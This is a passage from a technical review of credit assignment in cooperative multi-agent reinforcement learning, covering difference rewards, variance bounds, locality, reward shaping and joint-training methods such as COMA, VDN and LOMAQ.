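Balch's local reward belongs in the lower left of this table and the second theorem in the lower right. In Balch's soccer experiment, a planner with access to all four robots' local rewards could have learned that leaving the goal open hurt the team, which no robot could learn from its own reward. Bagnell and Ng's theorem doesn't strictly cover soccer, because every player can affect every other through the ball. But it shows that the information in local rewards can be used without giving each agent a selfish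 goal.

The theorems therefore strongly support part of the claim that local reward is faster, because they show that individual reward information can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. They do not show that agents pursuing their own rewards will ever reach the team's best policy.

### Gradient noise in larger teams

Later researchers have studied the same growth in policy-gradient methods. In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) compared two estimates of one agent's gradient. The first uses the value of the whole team's joint action. The second uses the value of the agent's own action, averaged over what its teammates might do. Both are correct on average, but the first is noisier. Its extra variance is at most

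$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Here ε is the largest advantage that any agent's choice can have over its average choice, *B* limits how sharply the agent's policy responds to its parameters, and γ is the discount factor. This is an upper limit, so the noise can grow in proportion to the team but doesn't have to. The growth that Yang and Liu measured in their congestion game is evidence that it sometimes grows this way.

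Kuba and colleagues also proved that *n* disappears from the limit if the learner subtracts a baseline, the expected value when the teammates' actions are fixed and only the agent's own action is random. This doesn't contradict Bagnell and Ng's lower bound, because the proof assumes that the learner already has exact values for every joint action. In the two-action task, a learner with those values would already know every agent's right action. A learner that has to estimate them from the team reward alone still needs at least the number of trials given by the 2005 theorem.

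Yang and Liu avoid the bound differently, by giving the learner information that doesn't come from the reward. Their method uses an engineering model of the system, such as a queueing model that prescribes balanced workloads for a group of servers. Each agent receives a signal indicating whether its action moved the system towards the prescribed state. In the congestion game, the variance of this signal levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards, while that of the ordinary gradient rose into the thousands.

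On a simulated cloud-scheduling task with two agents, their method did about as well as two standard methods that relied on the shared reward. With ten agents, their method scored −9.7 and the other two about −29 each, even though those two trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. Their method depends on a model whose prescribed state does not change with the agents' policies, and moving towards that state must always improve the team's result.

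Yang and Liu conclude that the number of samples needed does not depend on team size, but this holds only if the weight on the model's signal keeps increasing as the team grows. They fix the weight at 0.9 for teams of 100 or more, which leaves at least a hundredth of the ordinary gradient's variance. With the congestion game's figures, the variance for 1,500 agents would be about 57 instead of 5,700, which is much lower but still grows with the team.

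A third approach keeps the team's goal and discards only the rewards an agent cannot influence. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds on how much this reduces the variance of the agent's gradient, and finds that the reduction can grow linearly with the number of agents left out. Light A would still count light B's reward but drop the rewards of lights it never affects. This removes noise without making the agent selfish, but the learner needs a separate value for each agent, so it must observe or estimate local rewards.

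### When influence fades with distance

In a connected city, every light eventually affects every other, so strictly speaking there is nothing to discard. Distant effects may still be small enough to ignore. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) worked this out in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, using almost the same model as Bagnell and Ng. An effect travels at most one link per step, so an agent more than κ links away cannot affect agent *i*'s reward for at least κ + 1 steps. By then, discounting has multiplied the reward by γ<sup>κ+1</sup>. Changing anything beyond distance κ can therefore alter agent *i*'s expected future reward *Q<sub>i</sub>* by at most

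$$c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}$$

where *c* is a constant and ρ is no greater than γ. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) builds on the same property, which holds for any such network with bounded rewards and discounting.

In Qu and colleagues' algorithm, each agent learns from the rewards of all agents within distance κ. When κ is 0, the agent uses only its own state, action and reward, like an independent learner under local reward, and when κ spans the network, it uses everyone's. The designer can therefore choose a κ between local and team reward, with a known limit on the error from leaving out distant agents.

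Discounting alone gives a rather weak limit. With γ at 0.9, reducing the factor ρ<sup>κ+1</sup> below 1 percent requires a radius of 43 links, which covers 3,785 lights on a street grid. If the effects of past states also fade quickly, ρ is smaller. With ρ at 0.45, a radius of 5 is enough, which covers 61 lights. Even 61 may be too many, because the number of trials in the guarantee can grow exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood. With two states and two actions per light, a neighbourhood of radius 1 has 1,024 combinations of states and actions, and one of radius 2 has about 67 million.

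The guarantee is also weaker than Bagnell and Ng's, although Qu and colleagues don't assume a perfect planner. They show only that the algorithm gets close to a stationary point, where no small change in the policies would improve the team's result, though much better policies may exist.

Discounting makes distant agents unimportant partly by undervaluing effects that arrive late, the same bias that made the fast robot in the handover example prefer to work alone. Without discounting, an agent's influence does not have to fade with distance at all. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) examines when it does fade for teams that maximise their average reward over time.

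Chakraborty and colleagues found that the error from ignoring distant agents depends on the agents' policies as well as on the environment. In their simplest example, agent 2's next state copies agent 1's last action. Earlier tests were based on the worst case, so they classed the two agents as tightly linked. But if agent 1 acts almost the same way whatever its own state, a change in that state hardly affects agent 2. The researchers therefore combine three measurements: how strongly each agent's next state responds to the others' states, how strongly it responds to their actions, and how strongly each policy responds to changes in state. If the combined influence shrinks as it passes from agent to agent, the error from ignoring everything beyond distance κ shrinks exponentially as κ grows.

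More random policies respond less to changes in state, so they keep influence local. Agents usually act more randomly early in training than later. A radius that is wide enough at first may therefore become too small as the agents improve, and the signal could become a worse approximation of the team's interest. Chakraborty and colleagues' learning guarantee also relies on quantities that an agent cannot in general compute from local data.

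These results concern agents with finitely many states and actions. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to continuous quantities, such as voltages in a power network. Its error bound has two parts, and only the first shrinks with more samples. For neighbourhoods of a fixed size, halving the first part takes about four times as many samples. The second part includes the error from leaving out distant rewards, which the designer can reduce only by letting each agent learn from a wider neighbourhood. The analysis assumes that the learner already knows the local rewards and how each agent's state changes. Bagnell and Ng's learner had to estimate these from its trials.

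## Difference rewards: individual signals that serve the team

Bagnell and Ng's efficient learner is a single central planner. If the agents are to learn separately, the designer has to make each agent's reward reflect the team's interest. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) set two requirements for such a reward in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. It should be aligned with the team's result, and it should respond mainly to the agent's own action. Local reward often fails the first requirement, and global reward fails the second in large teams.

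### Alignment and sensitivity

Suppose agent *i* switches from action *a<sub>i</sub>* to *a<sub>i</sub>′* while the other agents' actions, written *a<sub>−i</sub>*, stay the same. An individual reward *g<sub>i</sub>* is aligned if

$$g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \ge g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \iff G(a_i', a_{-i}) \ge G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The agent then gains from a switch only if the team gains too. Wolpert and colleagues call such a system "factored". A system with global reward is factored because *g<sub>i</sub>* is *G*.

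Wolpert and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, under which any change that raises every agent's reward must also raise the team's result. Rewards that add up to *G* always meet this requirement, yet they can lead a team to its worst outcome. Balch's local soccer rewards also met it, but the teams that used them lost.

The second requirement, which they call learnability, is the reward's sensitivity to the agent's own action divided by its sensitivity to everyone else's actions. In the coin-flip team, this ratio falls under global reward as the team grows, whereas local reward does not depend on teammates' actions at all.

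### Subtracting what the team would have had anyway

The difference reward compares the team's actual result with the result it would have had if agent *i* had been absent or had taken a fixed default action *c<sub>i</sub>*:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Wolpert and colleagues named the difference reward the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

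The second term does not contain *a<sub>i</sub>*. When the agent switches actions, that term stays the same and cancels:

$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The agent's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the team's result. This property is stronger than alignment, which only requires the two to move in the same direction.

The subtraction also removes any part of the result that is the same with and without the agent. In the coin-flip team, the teammates' points appear in both terms and cancel, leaving the agent's own 1 or 0, so the difference reward equals the local reward. The two rewards differ in the version where the action that earns the agent a point also does 2 points of damage to the team. The difference reward is then −1 for the harmful action and 0 for the harmless one. An agent can learn the right choice by trying each action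 once, as quickly as it learned the wrong one under local reward.

The cancellation is complete only when the agent's effect on the team does not depend on what the others do. Otherwise some noise remains.

### Two robots at a bridge

Panait and Luke's narrow bridge example, with numbers added, shows how the three rewards differ. If both robots yield, they take turns and deliver 2 items each. If only one yields, it delivers none and the other delivers 3. If both push ahead, they deliver 1 each. A robot alone would deliver 3, so each robot's difference reward is the team's total minus 3.

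| Robot's choice | Partner's choice | Local reward | Global reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Yield | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Push | Yield | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Yield | Push | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Push | Push | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Under local reward, a robot earns 1 more by pushing than by yielding, whatever its partner does, so both robots learn to push and the team delivers 2 items. Under global or difference reward, a robot earns 1 more by yielding, so both learn to yield and the team delivers 4.

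With only two robots, the difference reward is no less noisy than the global one, because it subtracts the same 3 in every case. It helps in a larger team. Suppose 100 robots share 50 such bridges, two to a bridge, and choose at random while they learn. Every push lowers the team's total by one item, so under global reward each robot needs 198 tries of each choice, as in the coin-flip team of 100. Under difference reward, the other 49 bridges cancel out and only the partner's choice adds noise, so 2 tries of each are enough. Local reward is slower than difference reward, requiring 8 tries of each, because a partner's push lowers the robot's own reward by 2 items. It also leads the robot to settle on pushing, which is worse for the team.

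Making yielding the default action removes the remaining noise. The second term is then the team's result had this robot yielded, so the difference reward is always 0 for yielding and −1 for pushing, and one try of each is enough to learn which is better. The choice of default affects only the noise and cannot change which action is better for the robot, since the second term doesn't depend on the robot's actual action.

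### Choosing a night at the bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested the three kinds of reward on the bar problem with 168 agents, each picking one of seven nights every week. A night with *x* people is worth

$$x\,e^{-x/6}$$

which is highest when six attend. The team's result is the sum over the seven nights. There are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold, so the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh. This gives a total of 13.24.

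The local reward divides each night's value equally among the agents present. An agent on the crowded night receives almost nothing, but it would receive 0.31 by joining a night with six people. Agents therefore keep leaving the crowded night until all seven nights have 24 people. Each agent then receives 0.018, and the total across all nights is about 3.1.

The difference reward discourages that first move. A seventh person lowers a night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, so the difference reward for joining is about −0.03. The difference reward for staying on the crowded night is almost exactly 0, so the agent does better to stay.

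| | Local reward | Global reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score in a typical case at week 2,000 | 3.25 | 6.01 | 13.05 |
| Weeks to converge when all nights count | Stayed poor | 6,500 | Fewer than 220 |
| Weeks to converge when only one night counts | Stayed poor | 1,250 | About 250 |

This is a fairer test of speed than Balch's counts of policy changes. Agents reached the same optimal score with global and difference rewards, so we can compare the number of weeks each took to get there. The learning method and settings were also the same, and both rewards gave agents the right incentive. The cleaner individual information from difference rewards made learning at least five times faster in one version and more than 30 times faster in the other.

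The advantage of difference reward also grew with team size. In the version where one night counts, under global reward, small teams did well but larger teams were still far from the optimum after 2,000 weeks. Team size hardly affected agents under difference reward. These agents also needed less communication, because the reward terms for the other six nights cancel and each agent only has to know the attendance on its own night.

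Other experiments from the same group had similar results. In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert (2002) found that agents in a grid world did better with aligned, learnable rewards than with either team rewards or natural extensions of single-agent methods. *Quicker Q-Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* reports up to thirtyfold improvements over both conventional and local Q-learning in the largest grid worlds tested.

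Local reward can still match or beat difference reward when agents rarely interfere with each other. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014), four agents observed four points of interest on a grid. The team's result counted only the best observation of each point, while the local reward counted everything an agent saw, including points that a teammate was already observing. Local reward did as well as difference reward on a 10 × 10 grid and significantly better on a 100 × 100 grid where moves sometimes failed.

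Devlin and colleagues attribute the success of local reward on the small grid to its clean signal and the low risk of agents working against each other. On the large grid, the difference reward may also have given too little guidance. An agent that sees a point from farther away than a teammate adds nothing to the team's result, so its difference reward for that point stays at 0 until it becomes the nearest observer, whereas its local reward increases as it approaches.

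### Collisions in a foraging swarm

In the bar problem, an agent can calculate its difference reward from one attendance figure. Robots in a swarm may have much less information. Gal Kaminka and Yinon Douchan, in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, studied robots that collect items without communicating. A robot cannot count what the swarm has collected, but after each near-collision it can measure its avoidance time *A*, spent getting clear of the other robot, and its working time *P*, spent foraging until the next collision.

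Kaminka and Douchan prove that the swarm's result falls linearly as the total share of time spent on avoidance rises. The proof assumes that robots gain in proportion to their working time and that running costs are constant, so time can be used as a proxy for items.

An earlier reward, the Effectiveness Index, gave each robot its own share of avoidance time, which the robot tried to minimise:

$$EI_i = \frac{A_i}{A_i + P_i}$$

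This local measure creates the same bad incentive as at the bridge. At the entrance to the home area, robots bringing items in meet robots going out to search. The incoming robots should back off, but doing so lengthens their own avoidance time, so they have a reason to push forward.

The correction is a difference reward. Kaminka and Douchan add up the index over all robots and subtract what the sum would be without robot *i*. In the approximate form that they use for learning, this becomes

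$$AEI_i \approx \frac{A_i + \Delta A_{\text{others}}}{A_i + P_i}$$

where Δ*A*<sub>others</sub> is the avoidance time that the robot adds to the rest of the swarm. Suppose a robot has 10 seconds between collisions. If it pushes forward, it spends 2 of them on avoidance and costs the others 6 seconds. If it backs off, it spends 4 seconds and costs the others nothing. The original index is 0.2 for pushing and 0.4 for backing off, so it favours pushing. The corrected index is 0.8 for pushing and 0.4 for backing off.

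The robot cannot measure the time other robots lose, so it multiplies the number of nearby robots by an estimate of how much time each lost. Kaminka and Douchan tried several estimates, such as the robot's own avoidance time or the average time for its fastest avoidance method. An estimate of zero gives the original index.

The results depended on the guess and on the learning algorithm. In a simulated warehouse, 20 robots learned to choose between evading for 20 milliseconds and evading for 2,000 milliseconds. The uncorrected index did best with ordinary Q-learning, while the correction based on the least time-consuming method did best with a version of Q-learning that allows for intervals of different lengths. On a tabletop with four real robots, the best swarm always used the shorter evasion, and robots learning from the uncorrected index came very close to it. With eight robots, the best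 swarms used a mixture of short and long evasions.

*Swarms Can be Rational* (Douchan, Wolf and Kaminka, 2019), an earlier paper on the same approach, reported consistently optimal performance on physical and simulated robots. The later results are more mixed and suggest that a correction can be right in theory and still bring little benefit if the robots estimate their effect on others badly.

### Knowing what would have happened

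*Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why the second term of the difference reward is hard to calculate. The term depends on the state of the whole system and on every agent's action, which an agent seldom knows. Even if it did, it would also need the formula for the team's result, and often it has only the resulting number. Colby and colleagues develop one response, which is to let agents learn an approximation of the term from experience.

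An agent can also calculate its difference reward from only what it can see. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, call this the truncated difference utility. It is usually less noisy than the full version because it leaves out distant agents, but it is no longer guaranteed to be aligned with the team's reward. For example, an agent may claim full credit for observing a point that an unseen teammate has already covered. A second version replaces the unseen parts with an estimate of their expected effect, and is aligned only as far as that estimate is accurate.

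Tasks with several steps raise another difficulty, because an agent's action can change what its teammates do later. In the earlier handover example, the team made 10 deliveries when the fast robot worked alone and 14 when it passed its objects to the slower one. Suppose the designer calculates the subtracted term by deleting the fast robot's record and leaving the slower robot's unchanged. All 14 deliveries are in the slower robot's record, so the fast robot's difference reward is 14 − 14 = 0 for handing over and 10 − 0 = 10 for working alone. The worse policy gets the higher reward because the subtracted term depends on what the fast robot did.

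Wolpert and colleagues avoid this error by deleting everything the agent's action influenced, which they call its effect set. In this example, the effect set includes the slower robot's deliveries, so the difference reward becomes 14 for handing over and 10 for working alone. The designer needs to know which later events the agent influenced, but does not have to simulate what the team would have done instead. The altered record may even describe an impossible history.

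Rerunning the task without an agent can also give a misleading measure of that agent's contribution. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several regional agents pass their output to another agent, which writes the final report. To calculate each regional agent's difference reward, the researchers removed its output and had the report written again. The writing agent could partly compensate for the missing output, and it was also working from an unfamiliar kind of input. The difference therefore measured both what the missing agent had contributed and how well the writing agent coped without it.

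This does not by itself give a regional agent a bad incentive, since it cannot influence a report written without its output. But it can make the signal noisier. If *B* is the subtracted result, then

$$\text{Var}(G - B) = \text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(G, B)$$

Subtracting *B* reduces the variance only if *B* rises and falls closely enough with *G*, which may not happen if the rerun is erratic. Reruns also take a lot of compute when the agents write long texts. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes comparisons that need less compute and often reuse outputs the agents have already produced.

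### The climbing game

Even a perfectly calculated difference reward guarantees only that an agent gains when it changes its action alone and the team gains as a result. But some improvements require two agents to change at the same time. A standard example is Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 |
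|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: action 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best result is 11, but agents that start by choosing at random are unlikely to find it. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that, with a random partner, agent 1's three actions are worth −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average. Agent 2's are worth −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Action 1 looks bad to both agents because the partner often chooses action 2.

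In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, both agents therefore began by favouring action 3, for a payoff of 5. Agent 2 then discovered that action 2 raised the payoff to 6. Once it had switched, agent 1 found that action 2 was better for it too, and the payoff rose to 7. Both agents then stayed with action 2, because the payoff would fall to −30 or 6 if only agent 1 changed its action, and to −30 or 0 if only agent 2 did.

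This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Claus and Boutilier proved that independent learners in repeated games of this kind settle on an equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1, provided they keep trying every action while gradually exploring less. The proof does not guarantee that the equilibrium will be the best one.

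A difference reward does not remove this trap. With action 3 as the default, agent 1's difference rewards against a random partner average −10 for action 1, −11.3 for action 2 and 0 for action 3. These averages differ by the same amounts as under global reward, so action 1 still looks bad. At the payoff of 7, an agent that switches alone still loses exactly as much as the team does. A less noisy signal cannot help, because the payoffs have no noise and the partner's behaviour does make action 1 a poor choice.

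Agents can escape by learning more optimistically, giving less weight to results that are worse than expected. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports an average return of 275 for an optimistic method in repeated play, compared with 175, 175 and 150 for three others. With 25 rounds per episode, that is 11, 7, 7 and 6 per round. All the agents received the same team reward, so the improvement came from how they learned.

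### Potential-based shaping

A designer who knows roughly where the good results lie can also steer agents towards them with extra rewards, but the agents may pursue those rewards instead of the task. Devlin and colleagues recall an experiment in which a learner received a bonus for each step that it kept a simulated bicycle upright. The learner learned to ride in circles instead of heading for its destination.

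Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which expresses how promising the state seems. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever the agent gains by entering a promising state, it loses again on leaving. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and the extra reward adds up to −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best.

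Matarić's progress rewards did not have this safeguard in general. If a robot received a fixed bonus for each step towards home and an equal penalty for each step away, it could approach in ten small steps, retreat the same distance in one large step and gain a net nine bonuses. With a potential based on distance, the reward would depend on how far the robot moved towards or away from home, so the rewards for the approach and the retreat would cancel.

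Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the guarantee to teams by proving that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive it. But shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. For a Q-learner, it is equivalent to initializing the Q-table with the potentials, so the agents explore different actions at first and influence one another differently from then on.

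They demonstrated this with a game for two agents. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, worth 9, and a branch where the agents must coordinate. If they then pick the same action they receive 10, and if they pick different ones they lose 10. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times:

- **Without shaping:** the agents learned to coordinate in 72 percent of runs.
- **With potentials that favoured coordination:** they coordinated in every run.
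- **With potentials that favoured picking different actions:** they never coordinated, but settled on the safe branch. Mismatching is not an equilibrium, and the shaping could not make it one.
- **With bonuses that were not potential-based:** they learned to mismatch. They received 10 for entering the coordination branch and 30 for mismatching, so mismatching earned 30 in total, coordinating 20 and the safe branch 9.

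The policies of the badly shaped agents stopped changing after 10,000 episodes, while those of the unshaped agents took 29,000. By that measure alone, bad shaping made learning almost three times faster, but every badly shaped team ended with a worse result than most unshaped teams.

### Combining the two

Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping by adding the two:

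$$D_i + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They tested the combination on a beach version of the bar problem, in which 100 agents spread themselves over five sections, each most enjoyable with seven people. Agents using the combined reward converged 23.8 times faster than those using difference rewards alone and reached the highest team score. Convergence meant ten consecutive episodes within 5 percent of the agents' own final average.

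Much of that speed came from the designer's hint. The potentials directed seven particular agents to each of four sections and the other 72 to the middle one. This is the best possible arrangement under the enjoyment formula, and every agent could reach its section in one move. The factor of 23.8 therefore measures how much faster agents learn when the designer has almost given them the solution. Difference rewards still contributed, since agents given the same hint with global reward did less well. With a bad hint, the combined reward matched the final scores of global reward with its best hint.

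They also tried a method that needs no hint. It keeps the global reward and uses the result the team would get without the agent as the potential. This did significantly better than global reward alone in every test. Unlike a plain difference reward, it is also guaranteed to leave the equilibria unchanged. Devlin and colleagues point out that difference rewards must change the equilibria in some tasks. The handover example suggests how, since a term subtracted at each step can depend on what the agent did earlier.

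Shaping helped most on the 100 × 100 grid, where difference reward had done worse than local reward. The potential was the agent's distance from the centre, where all four agents started, and it gave no information about the location of the points of interest. Adding it raised the score under difference reward by 196 percent, well above the score for local reward with the same shaping. Without shaping, the agents probably had no incentive to spread out and explore, because a difference reward doesn't provide one when an agent's movements have not yet affected the team's result.

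## Estimating each agent's share of a team reward

Often nobody can calculate a difference reward, and agents receive only the team reward. An agent can still try to estimate its own share of that reward and learn from the estimate. When the estimate is accurate, the agent gets much of the clean information that local reward provides, though errors can slow its learning or lead it to learn the wrong behavior.

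### Separating an agent's reward from its teammates'

Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, treat everything that an agent's teammates earn as a slowly drifting background. When the agent is in state *i* at time *t*, the team reward is

$$g_t = r(i) + b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + z_t$$

Here *r(i)* is the agent's own fixed contribution in that state, and *b<sub>t</sub>* is the other agents' contribution. The drift *z<sub>t</sub>* is random with mean zero. The agent observes only *g<sub>t</sub>*, so it estimates *r(i)* for each state and runs ordinary Q-learning on those estimates instead of the team reward.

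It makes the estimates with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden quantities through indirect measurements. The filter stores an estimate of every *r(i)* and of *b*, along with the uncertainty of each estimate and the way their errors are related. After each reward, it corrects every estimate *x* by a share of the gap *e* between the actual and the predicted reward:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + K_x\, e, \qquad e = g_t - \big(\hat r(i) + \hat b\big), \qquad K_x = \frac{\text{Cov}(x,\ r(i)+b)}{\text{Var}(r(i)+b)}$$

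The uncertainty about *b* grows by a fixed amount at each step, because the teammates may have changed.

Suppose a litter collector contributes 10 at the bin and nothing in the park. Its teammates' total starts at 50 and rises by 10 at every step.

| Step | Place | Teammates' total | Team reward | Estimate for bin | Estimate for park | Estimated rise in teammates' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
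| 1 | Bin | 50 | 60 | 60 | – | 0 |
| 2 | Park | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | Park | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 4 | Park | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 | Bin | 90 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

After four steps, an agent that averaged its team rewards would rate the park at 70 and the bin at 60, and prefer the park. The filter rates them equally. When the agent returns to the bin, the reward there has risen by 40. The agent saw 20 of that rise while it stayed in the park, so the other 20 must have happened during its two moves between places. The filter assigns 10 to each move. This means the teammates had already gained 10 when the agent first reached the park, so the park is worth 50 instead of 60. The filter now estimates the correct gap of 10 between the two places.

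Both estimates are still 50 too high, because the filter attributes the teammates' starting level to the agent. No amount of data can correct this, since adding a constant to every *r(i)* and subtracting it from *b* fits the rewards equally well. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, all the estimates were about 4 too low. A constant error does no harm in a task that runs indefinitely, like theirs. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, an agent that overestimates its reward at every step could have a reason to delay reaching it.

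### How well the filter worked

Chang and colleagues first tested the filter on a single agent in a grid of 25 squares, where one square gave a reward of 20 and another gave 10. They added an artificial drift to the rewards, which then ranged from about −10 to 250. The filter recovered the correct relative rewards and the agent learned the best policy, while ordinary Q-learning did not.

Chang and colleagues then gave ten agents the sum of everyone's rewards on the same kind of grid. In a typical run, seven of the filtering agents found the best policy and three settled on slightly worse ones, which they attribute mostly to the exploration rate. Without the filter, about half the agents found the best policy early but "unlearned" it once the others' improvement raised the team reward.

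The third kind of test simulated a wireless network on a 4 × 4 grid, with eight mobile relay nodes, two moving sources and one receiver. A relay's value depends on where the other relays are, so the team reward is not a simple sum of individual contributions. Over ten runs of 100,000 steps, the network still performed better with the filtering agents than with ordinary Q-learners.

The model of teammates can fail when they are all learning, because their total reward tends to rise and the drift no longer averages zero. Chang and colleagues suggest adding a trend term to the filter. If the agent's own reward varies at random, the filter needs another term for that noise.

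The filter can misattribute delayed effects. It credits a state with any change in team reward that regularly occurs while the agent is there, including an immediate effect on teammates. But in the earlier handover example, the slower robot delivers an object six steps after the fast robot hands it over, so the filter would credit that delivery to the background or to wherever the fast robot was by then. The ten-agent test could not reveal this weakness because those agents did not affect one another's rewards.

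### Training the agents together

Later researchers trained agents jointly in simulation, using an approach called centralised training with decentralised execution. A central program receives every agent's observations and actions during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the team's value as a sum of per-agent values:

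$$Q(\text{all histories, all actions}) \approx \sum_i \tilde Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is what agent *i* has seen and done. The central program adjusts all the networks together so that their sum predicts the team's future reward. Each agent then simply picks the action with the highest value in its own network.

Value decomposition reduces the noise from teammates by comparing the team reward with the sum of all agents' predictions, whereas an independent learner compares it with only its own prediction. If the other litter collectors bring in 8 pieces and their networks predicted 8, those pieces cancel and the remaining error concerns this agent. The cancellation is poor early in training, when the teammates' networks predict badly.

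Sunehag and colleagues tested value decomposition on seven tasks in two-player mazes, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes each. It clearly beat both independent learners and fully central control on final score and on the area under the learning curve, which also reflects learning speed. In one game, Fetch, the team earned 3 points when a player picked up an object and 5 when that player dropped it off. An agent's learned value rose just before its own deliveries, although the reward did not indicate which player had made them. Because all the tasks had only two players, the tests did not measure how the advantage changes with team size.

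They also describe a lazy agent problem that more trials might not fix. Once one player has learned a useful policy, the second player's exploration interferes with the first player and lowers the team reward, so the second player learns to do nothing. Value decomposition did not always prevent this. In Fetch with a single corridor, the problem persisted until the players shared one network.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method called COMA. Its central program learns a critic, a network that estimates the long-term team value *Q(s, a)* of every joint action. Each agent has its own policy, which the program adjusts according to

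$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q(s, a_i', a_{-i})$$

where π<sub>*i*</sub>(*a<sub>i</sub>′*) is the probability that the agent would choose *a<sub>i</sub>′*. This resembles a difference reward, but it compares the agent's action with its average choice, so nobody has to pick a default. At the narrow bridge, if the partner yields, the team delivers 4 when the agent also yields and 3 when it pushes. An agent that chooses at random averages 3.5, so yielding scores +0.5 and pushing −0.5. Because *Q* covers future rewards, delayed effects on teammates count too.

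Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, with three to five units per team. Its average win rates on four maps were 87, 81, 82 and 47 percent. A version with a central critic but no counterfactual comparison averaged 83, 71, 76 and 39 percent and learned more slowly on every map. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap on all but one map, so the gain in final win rate is less certain than it looks from the averages.

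Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that COMA's critic is unnecessarily hard to learn because its training target includes its own estimates of future value, which keep changing. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, applies the same comparison to the immediate team reward. When the reward formula is unknown, a variant called Dr.ReinforceR trains a central network to predict the reward for each state and joint action, which is an ordinary regression problem. Each agent's policy then learns from the actual team reward minus the network's estimate of what the agent's average choice would have earned.

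They ran both methods ten times on two 10 × 10 grid tasks. In one, agents had to spread out over landmarks, and in the other, keep a randomly moving prey in sight. With the exact reward formula, Dr.Reinforce learned good policies throughout. The variant with the learned network matched it on the landmark task with three agents. With larger teams, the variant did worse than the exact version but still beat COMA. On the prey task, it performed almost as well as the exact version.

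Castellini and colleagues also prove that the subtracted terms leave each agent's average gradient unchanged. The proof works for a one-step task, but over several steps, as in the handover example, the later terms depend on the agent's earlier actions. On average, these terms cancel the delayed effects of those actions, so the agent learns mainly from the immediate effects. This probably mattered little on the landmark task, where moving closer to an uncovered landmark raises the reward.

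### LOMAQ: using local rewards for the team's goal

The joint methods above learn from the team reward alone, even when local rewards are available. Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Locality Matters*, designed LOMAQ to use local rewards without making the agents selfish.

The designer divides the team into groups, which can be as small as one agent. The central program learns a function *F<sub>J</sub>* for each group *J*, which predicts that group's future reward from the agents' utilities:

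$$F_J(U_1, \dots, U_n) \approx \text{future reward of group } J$$

A utility *U<sub>i</sub>* scores each of agent *i*'s actions, and the agent picks the action with the highest score. The program trains each group's function *F<sub>J</sub>* on that group's reward, which is much less noisy than the team's. An agent's utility is also an input to the functions of neighbouring groups, so its score for an action reflects the action's effect on those groups.

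LOMAQ requires that no *F<sub>J</sub>* falls when a utility rises. If this holds, an agent that maximises its own utility does the best it can for every group at once, and therefore for the team. When the whole team is one group, LOMAQ becomes QMIX, an earlier method that extends value decomposition from sums to any function with this property.

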